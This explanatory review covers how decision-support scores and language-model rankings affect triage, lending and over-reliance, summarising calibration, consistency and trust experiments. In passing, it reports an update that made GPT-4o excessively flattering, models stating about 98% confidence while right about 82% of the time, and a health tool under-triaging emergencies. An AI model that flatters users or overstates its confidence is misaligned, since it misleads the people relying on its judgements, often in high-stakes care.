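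This study examined how physicians reasoned and what they found useful, but not whether their decisions improved. It was part of the research that led the team to expect less prescriptive advice to leave physicians more room to think. In the later trial with 228 physicians, however, the most prescriptive advice, if anything, did best. Satisfaction ratings also don't show whether decisions improved. In the insurance experiment, people found the system slightly more useful and satisfying when it showed its uncertainty, even though they relied on it less. They could have liked the display whether or not it improved their predictions.

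### Replacing the score with a yes or no

If one recommendation can work at least as well as several, a score may also contain too much detail. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this with about 150 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists reviewed simplified versions of real loan applications and decided whether to approve them. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time and paid the specialists 10 cents for each correct decision.

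Specialists made some decisions without AI help. For others, they saw either an AI system's full probability score or only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Reducing a score to a few categories is called coarsening. When specialists saw only whether the score was above 50%, they were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full score and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score.

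This is surprising, because anyone who has the full score can work out whether it is above 50%, so a perfectly rational reader could never do worse with it. In this experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application gave no information beyond the AI's score, and a correct approval was worth the same as a correct refusal. The best policy was therefore to approve whenever the score was above 50%. Specialists departed from this policy because they gave their own opinion too much weight.

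Suppose a specialist averages her own estimate with the AI's score, and approves if the result is above 50%. Suppose also that AI scores above 50% average 75%, and scores below 50% average 25%. If she sees only a "yes" or "no" instead of the exact score, she uses 75% for a "yes" and 25% for a "no".

| AI's score | Her own estimate | Her decision with the full score | Her decision with yes or no | Best decision |
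|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Refuse (average 45%) | Approve (average 52.5%) | Approve |
| 45% | 70% | Approve (average 57.5%) | Refuse (average 47.5%) | Refuse |
| 95% | 20% | Approve (average 57.5%) | Refuse (average 47.5%) | Approve |

The coarser signal corrects her first two decisions. A score of 60% is too weak to overcome her doubts, but she finds a "yes" more persuasive because it could also stand for a much higher score. Her third decision gets worse because a "yes" is less persuasive than the 95% score it replaces. Coarsening helps if mistakes like the first two are more common than mistakes like the third.

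The specialists may also have counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with X-rays. For example, a specialist might lower an estimate because of a weak credit history, then lower it again because of an AI score that already reflects that history. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their method to work whatever the error is, and the experiment doesn't show which error mattered most.

Even the 50% signal closed only about 40% of the gap between specialists' decisions with the full score and the best possible decisions. The benefit of AI help also varied widely, with men gaining nearly four times as much as women, although both did about equally well without it. Using a statistical model of specialists' past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that a threshold tailored to each specialist would add another 2.5 points of accuracy.

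Given the choice, over half of the specialists preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full score. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up more than a third of their per-case bonus for it. Unlike the sepsis research, this research provides evidence on both preferences and accuracy, and both favour the simpler display.

The finding doesn't apply everywhere. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a 2025 study by Agarwal and others in which online volunteers checked facts with AI help, and a coarser signal was no better than the full one. Coarsening could do harm where people know something the AI doesn't. A loan officer who has just learned that an applicant lost his job needs to know whether "yes" means 51% or 99%, because the news should change her decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second. The specialists in the experiment also couldn't ask for more documents.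 If they had been able to, a score of 51% would have given them a good reason to ask, which they wouldn't have seen from a plain "yes".

The choice of threshold also affects how much a signal helps. As the theory predicted, the 50% signal produced better decisions than the signals at 30% and 70%, because the best decision changed at 50%. This may explain why a coarse label helped with loans but probably caused waste with kidneys, where nobody had chosen the 85% threshold on this basis.

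For triage, a yes-or-no signal is often too coarse. If 40 patients get a "yes" and the ward has 10 free beds, staff still have to choose among them. A few broad bands would keep more of the ranking and would stop staff from treating small differences within a band as meaningful. But a boundary at 70 would put patients scoring 68 and 71 in different bands, making the gap between them look larger than it does with the raw scores.

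## How reliable are the scores and rankings that language models give?

Most of the scores discussed so far came from a fixed formula, such as KDPI, or from a model that researchers fitted to past cases. A nurse can now also paste three patients' notes into a language model and ask which patient to see first. The reply may give each patient a score that looks just like one from a fitted model but is produced quite differently.

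### How a language model produces a number

KDPI adds up the same terms for every donor, so the same eight facts always give the same result. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token is a word, part of a word or a number. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. If "71" has a probability of 30% and "75" has 20%, a second run of the same request could easily give 75.

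A risk score written by a language model can be informative, because the model has learned from a great deal of medical text. But a model that writes "71%" may not have calculated how often such patients have the outcome. Some systems let the model run a calculator such as CRASH and report the result. The accuracy of that score depends on the calculator and on the facts the model took from the notes. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether it came from a calculator.

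Language models also tend to write the same risk score for many cases. *TRIAGE* (2026) found that the scores they wrote for hospital patients clustered on a few values, so patients with the same score can't be ranked against each other.

Language models can also misread probabilities expressed in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that they assign higher probabilities than people do to both negative and positive expressions of likelihood. If a doctor's note calls sepsis "unlikely", a model may infer a higher chance of sepsis than the doctor intended.

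### Four ways to obtain a confidence

Suppose a hospital asks a language model whether a patient will need intensive care within a day. It could get a measure of confidence in four ways, and all four could give different figures for the same patient (these are invented):

| Method | Result | What the figure measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | "80% sure" | What the model writes when asked | Often too high, and depends on the wording of the request |
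| Read the token probabilities | "Yes" 92%, "no" 8% | How strongly the model favours one next token over another | Many companies don't provide them |
| Repeat the question | "Yes" in 7 of 10 runs | How stable the answer is | Takes longer, and misses errors that recur in every run |
| Train the model to report calibrated confidence | "65% sure" | A written number that training has moved closer to how often the model is right | May not hold for new kinds of cases |

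A model can give the same answer every time even when the outcome is uncertain. If a patient's risk is 70%, the best yes-or-no answer is always "yes", so a good model might say "yes" in ten runs out of ten. A model can also repeat the same mistake. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran several triage systems ten times on each of 50 medical scenarios, and one system got one scenario wrong all ten times.

Token probabilities seem better than written numbers at separating patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. *TRIAGE* cites a 2024 comparison that found this across six open models and five medical datasets, with larger gaps for smaller models. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which written confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities. Both can be true because separating patients by outcome (discrimination) is different from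 giving probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs (calibration). Token probabilities may also become less useful when a model reasons at length before it answers. That reasoning may make "yes" almost certain to come next, even if it rested on a guess.

Training a model to state calibrated risks is hard because medical records show whether a patient died but not what her risk was. If developers used the outcome as the target, the model would learn to write only 0% or 100%. They can instead reward it for a low Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If a model is right about a certain kind of question 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives a worse score of 0.30.

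Another approach is to teach a model to state how often its repeated answers would agree, so that users need only one run. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The method registered in advance failed. A later fix worked, but that result is weaker evidence because the fix came after the failure.

### Stated confidence in recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a book, or for something that only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

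Guessing at random among four answers and always stating 25% confidence gives an average Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than this random-guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the answers right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143. Its actual score was lower, and therefore better, because it gave higher probabilities to answers that were right. For triage, this ability matters as much as calibration.

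Newer models aren't always better calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost all its answers. Its confidence in these answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on ordinary questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

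A confidence that is almost always 98% can't help a user decide which answers to check. When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave only five answers a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of them were wrong. A lower confidence may therefore be a useful warning, but five answers are too few to be sure.

Stated probabilities can be more informative when a model uses more of the scale. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry and analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its discrimination was 0.714, so the stated probabilities gave some guide to which problems it would solve. But the model was predicting its own success at mathematics, which is quite different from predicting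 a patient's outcome.

### Three patients, five runs

In this invented example, a nurse gives a language model the notes of three patients and asks for an urgency score from 0 to 100 for each. She then repeats the request four times in new conversations.

| Run | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 72 | 66 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 70 | 76 | 64 | B, A, C |
| 3 | 77 | 71 | 62 | A, B, C |
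| 4 | 69 | 78 | 71 | B, C, A |
| 5 | 76 | 73 | 67 | A, B, C |
| Average | 74 | 74 | 66 | A and B tied, then C |

In the first run, A led B by 6 points and B led C by 6 points. If she had stopped there, the two gaps would have looked equally meaningful. Over five runs, A and B averaged the same score, while C scored below B every time and averaged 8 points less than either.

Lowering the temperature would make the replies more alike, but it wouldn't add any information about the patients. The average is also based only on what is in the notes. If nobody recorded C's chest pain, all five runs could rank C too low, and the agreement between them would make the mistake look well supported.

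### Changes in wording and order

Repeating an identical request is a fairly easy test of whether a model's ratings are stable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, also tested whether ratings changed when the request was arranged differently. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 200 film reviews on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. Repeating the same request changed between 0% and 16% of a model's ratings. Reversing the numbers, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", changed 8.5% to 19.5%.

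The requests also contained examples of rated reviews. Moving these examples changed between 13.5% of ratings (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). These figures count a review if any of three arrangements gave a different rating, so there were more chances for a change than in the other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when the examples came after the review. Repeating requests alone would not have revealed this problem, because the model gave exactly the same ratings each time.

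The order of the cases can also affect the result. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often models preferred the first of two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of an even split, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Order could still affect a model with an even split, because the model could favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that, in recommendation tasks, reducing the average bias was not enough to make a ranking reliable.

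### Ranking homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) tested how language models rank real homeless households in St. Louis, using records that included their answers to the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, compared households in pairs, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The researchers did this twice with each model. The correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

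The rankings also had little relationship to the households' VI-SPDAT totals. This is weaker evidence against the models, because the totals vary between interviews.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel et al., 2026) found much more stable rankings of the same households. It used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was about 0.85 or higher, so at least 92% of pairs kept their order. Among 325 single adults, almost 3,900 pairs could still be reversed.

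Both studies used Llama 3 8B, so its improvement can't be due to a better model. The researchers had rewritten the request several times to get consistent answers. The new version defined vulnerability, asked for a short explanation and allowed a tie. They also used a low temperature. It isn't clear which change helped most. An agency that wrote its own request could unknowingly get rankings as unstable as those in the first study.

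A stable ranking can also be based on contradictory judgements. Pokharel and colleagues counted circular judgements, in which a model rates household A as more vulnerable than B, B as more vulnerable than C, and C as more vulnerable than A. For families, Qwen2.5 7B produced the most stable rankings of the three models but also the most circular judgements, which occurred in about 5% of all groups of three households (random answers would give 25%). The algorithm still has to put one of the three first, and the final list doesn't show the contradiction. Sometimes a model chose one household but gave an explanation that supported the other.

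Neither study shows how the largest commercial models would perform. The researchers used small models because they could run them on their own computers and keep the records private. Housing agencies concerned about privacy might also choose small models. The 2026 study measured only consistency, so a model that consistently ranked the wrong households first would have scored well.

### Triage of patients

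*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with emergency physicians on 39,375 real patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The physicians had given each patient one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index. The best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' level for about 62% of patients. Their weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

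These were 2025 models, and newer versions have since come out. Physicians also make mistakes, so the figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

A completed record is an easier test than a real triage conversation, in which facts come out one at a time. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models progressively longer portions of conversations between nurses and patients. All six did worse than on completed records. The best reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, while three expert clinicians reached 0.887 to 0.929 on the same conversations. The models tended to stick with the patient's main complaint instead of adjusting to later information. A language model wrote most of the conversations in the study, so results might differ for real ones.

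*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds of a different recommendation were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

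Other systems err in the opposite direction, so users can't assume that a language model's triage errs in a particular direction. In *ALLMTS*, two general systems tended to rate patients as more urgent than they were, and one that searched the web changed its answer to 13 of the 50 scenarios over ten runs. The study's own system, which follows a clinical guideline step by step, was right in all ten runs for 47 scenarios. This is promising, but there were few scenarios and the system's developers ran the test.

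High accuracy can also reflect an easy mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy on 50 scenarios. Half of the scenarios needed immediate care, so always sending the patient to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models did well on these urgent cases and made more mistakes telling patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home.

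### Reading crisis reports

Language models may be more useful to aid agencies for sorting information than for ranking crises. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested how well 46 models labelled the needs described in 150 synthetic interviews. Several were about as reliable as experienced human coders. But the models differed in how well they recognised concerns such as discrimination and physical safety, and needs that people expressed indirectly. If a model misses these, even a consistent score based on its labels will leave them out.

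A score is easier to check if the model looks for specific facts and counts them. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) ranks messages from 0 to 6 by how many useful details they contain, such as where people need aid and whether the roads are open. A reader can trace a 4 to four details in the message. However, the score measures how useful the message is to responders, not how badly its author needs help, so a message that says only "help us" would score close to zero even if its author were trapped under a building.

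*Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) also scores evidence in humanitarian reports, and it attaches the supporting passages so that people can check them. It warns against basing decisions on the results alone, partly because some regions get much less coverage than others.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says that a model can reduce the harm from its errors by expressing uncertainty or by giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

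Anthropic wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, according to the constitution that sets out how the model should behave. hugobowne's summary in *Claude's Constitution* lists calibration among these standards and quotes Anthropic's view that being unhelpful or too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful or dishonest. A reply that hides a tie would be poorly calibrated, and one with so many warnings that a nurse can't use it would be too cautious.

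These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibits this. GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly constant 98% also conveys little uncertainty.

### Ways to answer a request for a ranking

A language model can phrase a ranking in several ways. For the three patients in the invented example, it could reply:

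| Form of reply | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score each | A 78, B 72, C 66 | Quick to read and sort | Makes A and B look 6 points apart |
| An interval for each | A 69–78, B 71–78, C 62–71 | Shows that the scores overlap | Covers only the variation between runs |
| Tiers with ties | First A and B, then C | Separates only the patients that the runs separate | Somebody must break the tie |
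| No order for close cases | "The notes don't show whether A or B is more urgent. What is B's blood pressure?" | Points to missing information | Takes time, and doesn't help if nobody can get the answer |

The intervals in the table come from the five runs. If a model writes an interval such as "69 to 78" in a single reply, that interval is generated text and needs testing, just as the score does.

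Tiers seem the best default when staff have a little time. Wang and colleagues varied eight features of the task and the model, and only one change, using fewer levels, consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Part of that gain is automatic because a two-level scale offers fewer ways to be wrong than a five-level one, but triage often doesn't need the extra levels. Tiers also let a hospital decide openly how to break ties, for example by waiting time, instead of leaving it to chance variation between runs or the order in which someone pasted the notes.

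Refusing to rank A and B makes sense if a quick measurement could separate them, as the further test did for Beth. Otherwise, the nurse faces the same decision with less time. A model that refused whenever it was uncertain would also be useless for many real patients.

There is a good case for giving a single clear answer when someone has to act at once, like the statistician choosing between two buses. If A and B really are tied, either choice is reasonable and a delay could harm both. The sepsis trial also gave no sign that physicians decide better with several options than with one recommendation.

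A clear answer can still mention uncertainty if the decision comes first. A nurse can read "Take A now. B is almost as urgent, so check B next" in a few seconds and know both what to do and that B is not a much less urgent case.

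## Do people overlook uncertainty when a language model gives a confident answer?

A reply such as "Take A now. B is almost as urgent" helps only if the nurse takes in the second sentence, and many replies have no such sentence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that language models use few hedging words. Several recent experiments have tested how people use such answers.

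### Film questions with wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had to rely on their own knowledge, while others could ask an AI system. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

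The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong because, if its advice were good, it would be sensible to copy it instead of writing "I don't know", and they would learn little from a fall in "I don't know" answers. They asked about details too minor for people to have written much about online, which a language model would probably make up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. From the second experiment (1b) onwards, participants saw stored replies from the model, because the live system had sometimes failed to respond.

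| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
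| 4 (AI answer shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right. The AI's answers therefore filled gaps in people's knowledge but also replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own.

In experiment 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, people without AI had a fairly accurate idea of how little they knew, while people with AI overestimated their accuracy by about 66 points.

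People who declined to answer also gave ratings, and they were more common in the group without AI, which may explain part of this rise. But even if they had all given ratings of zero, the average for the questions people answered would have been only 29.6 / 0.83 ≈ 36.

This is better evidence of displacement than most studies of risk scores provide, because it includes both a measure of belief and a group that judged the same questions without AI. When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid off on average if the chance of being right was above 50%. The AI group's average confidence was 73.5, which gives an expected gain of 0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents. Most of these people were probably acting on a mistaken belief rather than ignoring doubts they had.

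The figures for declining to answer are harder to interpret than the confidence ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so some of the people counted may not have bothered to answer, and the AI's answer gave such people something easy to type.

### Was it unreasonable to believe the AI?

Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model couldn't answer, so someone whose chatbot usually gets film facts right had some reason to expect the same here. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. When the researchers tried three better models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the vehicle question but often got the others right.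 Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and by that standard some participants may not have over-relied at all.

But participants also had their own memories to compare with the advice, and they seem to have made little use of them. Two of the 18 stored replies (a green turtle and a white kit) match answers that the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every reply would have got about 11% right on average. In the three experiments that reported accuracy, the AI groups without money at stake got 7% to 11% right, about what we would expect from copying nearly every reply.

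The experiments also can't show whether the AI's confident tone mattered, because every stored reply was a flat statement with no hedge or confidence figure. A reply such as "I think the turtle is grey, but I'm not sure" might have reduced the rate of declining just as much, since it would still have given people something to write. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish: people trust the AI, having an answer available makes them feel they have less to lose by committing to one, or fluent text suppresses the doubt that would otherwise make them pause.

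### What money changed

The payments made people more careful with the AI. In experiment 2, participants asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.4 when it wasn't. In experiment 3, which reminded them of the payments at every question, the figures were 4.5 and 5.3. Experiment 4 showed everyone the advice, but the share of correct answers still doubled with payments, from 7% to 14%, so people must have overruled the AI more often.

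Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered a more specific prediction that money would make people decline more often, but that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. None of the three experiments found this negative interaction between AI and money (p = 0.31, 0.51 and 0.78).

In experiment 2, money had no clear effect on declining in either group, so there was little effect for AI to weaken. In experiment 3, money increased declining by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In experiment 4, the increases were about 5 points without AI and 6 points with it.

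These results leave open whether AI changes how people respond to incentives. The margin of error in experiment 3 allows for AI having reduced the effect of money by as much as 11 percentage points, or increased it by as much as 5. The answer also depends on whether we measure the effect in percentage points or proportionally. Money raised the rate of declining by 6.1 points with AI (from 1.7% to 7.8%) and by 9 points without it (from 31.7% to 40.7%). Proportionally, the effect was larger with AI, where the rate more than quadrupled, than without it, where the rate rose by less than a third.

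Even so, the AI group's confidence led to larger losses. When money was at stake in experiment 3, people without AI got 27% of questions right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing an average of about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

Participants in the film experiments often had no way to work out the answer, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that people could solve by thinking. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting.

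In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Those people opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

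The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones, so wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

Confidence in the answers averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Some of this increase was justified. If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access to it solved about (71 + 32) / 2 ≈ 51% of the puzzles, roughly 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence rose by 12 points, so they became more overconfident. In a later experiment that asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

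A 30-second limit per puzzle did not clearly make people who opened the chat more likely to follow wrong advice (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). However, people who rejected the advice under time pressure were less likely to find the right answer themselves. This could matter in a busy emergency department, where a nurse may doubt a ranking but have no time to work out a better one.

In the third experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for people who got neither. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all advice. Because they got both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

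### Learning whether the AI was right

Feedback seems to matter a lot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much the model still influenced participants.

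When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they relied on a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and on a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the right assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two rates without feedback, so people apparently had not learned which assistant to trust.

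The questions were hard enough to explain this. In a pretest, students got 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so most people had no good way to check the arguments. But participants had committed to an answer and rated their confidence before the discussion, so forming an opinion first doesn't fully protect people from a persuasive reply, although it may help those who know more about the subject.

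Conversation also seems to increase a model's influence. Jones and colleagues found that discussions with a language model persuaded people considerably more than a one-line message giving the model's answer. In another experiment, people relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisors 65%. However, the models had instructions to argue for one side, which a hospital would not normally give them.

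Triage staff rarely get feedback this clear, because treatment can hide whether a score was right. If the results of this experiment apply to triage, staff could use a poor system for months without learning to trust it less. No experiment described here followed triage staff for long enough to find out.

### Hedges, percentages and long explanations

These experiments varied whether the AI was available or correct, but testing whether its apparent confidence matters requires varying how certain its replies sound. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants saw a question and a language model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

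With the model's normal explanations, participants were poor at spotting wrong answers. Their estimates scored only about 0.60 for discrimination between right and wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance. The model's token probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the model's reliability that its explanations didn't convey.

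People also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. But as in the film experiments, the questions weren't a typical sample. The researchers had deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the two models that answered multiple-choice questions got only 50% and 55% right.

In a second set of experiments, people read replies in which the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". They believed the less certain replies less, which shows that they noticed the hedges. They also believed longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34.

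Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's token probabilities, so that the model wrote "not sure" only when its probability was low. People's beliefs became more accurate, but their own answers did not. Most people had no better answer of their own. People agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

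This estimate is based on ratings selected after the experiment because their wording happened to match the probability. Nobody saw a series of hedges that consistently matched the probability, and people who did might learn to take hedges more seriously. The models were also old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o).

The wording of a hedge may also matter. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. In their own experiment, they gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's replies, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The other groups each saw one of three formats: a single percentage for the whole reply, a percentage for each step of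 the reasoning, or coloured shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

A single percentage made people less confident in their own answers and did not make them agree with the model more. This is some evidence that putting a number beside an answer doesn't always make it more persuasive, although this number expressed uncertainty. Shading individual words increased agreement with the model. Percentages for each step led people to check fewer outside sources, perhaps because the breakdown itself seemed like a check.

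None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, but each group had only about 48 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. The percentages also came from the model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept replies whose percentages were unreliable. The experiment therefore tested the kind of uncertainty display that people might realistically get, and it doesn't show how well an accurate one would work.

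### Physicians and a language model

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% on their own to 82.6% with a language model. This gain helps balance the results of the film experiments, which were designed to remove most of the benefit of AI.

The physicians also gave up some correct answers. Physicians who were right kept their answer about 65% of the time (95% interval 51% to 78%) when the model was wrong, and those who were wrong switched about 64% of the time when the model was right.

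Physicians were much more likely to follow advice that came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. When correct advice contradicted their own wrong answers, they adopted 77% of it with a citation and 34% without one. When incorrect advice contradicted their own right answers, they resisted only 35% of it with a citation, compared with 92% without one. They seem to have treated a citation as a sign that the advice was right, although the answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways too. A citation is also different from stated confidence, although both can make an answer look well founded.

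Skill may help people respond to signs of confidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested national security decisions made with help from an AI system that wasn't a language model. People changed their answers more often when the description of the AI inspired more confidence. Those who had done best in a practice round changed about 20% of their answers when the description inspired more confidence and 16% when it inspired less. Those who had done badly changed their answers at about the same rate with either description. However, the practice round didn't measure professional training, and the descriptions covered the whole system rather than its certainty about each case.

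### From film questions to triage

None of these experiments had a language model rank cases with and without its uncertainty, so any conclusion about triage is an inference.

Anyone with the film can check the turtle's colour, but no one can tell from one patient's outcome whether a 70% risk estimate was right. Errors in risk estimates are therefore harder to notice, which could make displacement worse. But people know that patients are unpredictable, so they may doubt a forecast about a patient more than a plain statement about a football kit.

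Triage nurses can also rarely answer "I don't know", because somebody has to be seen first. The closest they can come is to treat two patients as tied, ask a colleague or check something before deciding. Suppose a nurse reads a language model's recommendation to see patient A before patient B. The notes support only a 55% chance that A is more urgent, but the recommendation leaves her 75% sure. Getting the order wrong would do 100 points of harm, and a blood pressure reading would show which patient is more urgent.

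She thinks the reading would prevent 0.25 × 100 = 25 points of harm on average, but it would really prevent 0.45 × 100 = 45. If the delay causes 10 points of harm, she will still take the reading, and if it causes 60, she will rightly skip it. Her false confidence changes the decision only if the delay causes between 25 and 45 points of harm.

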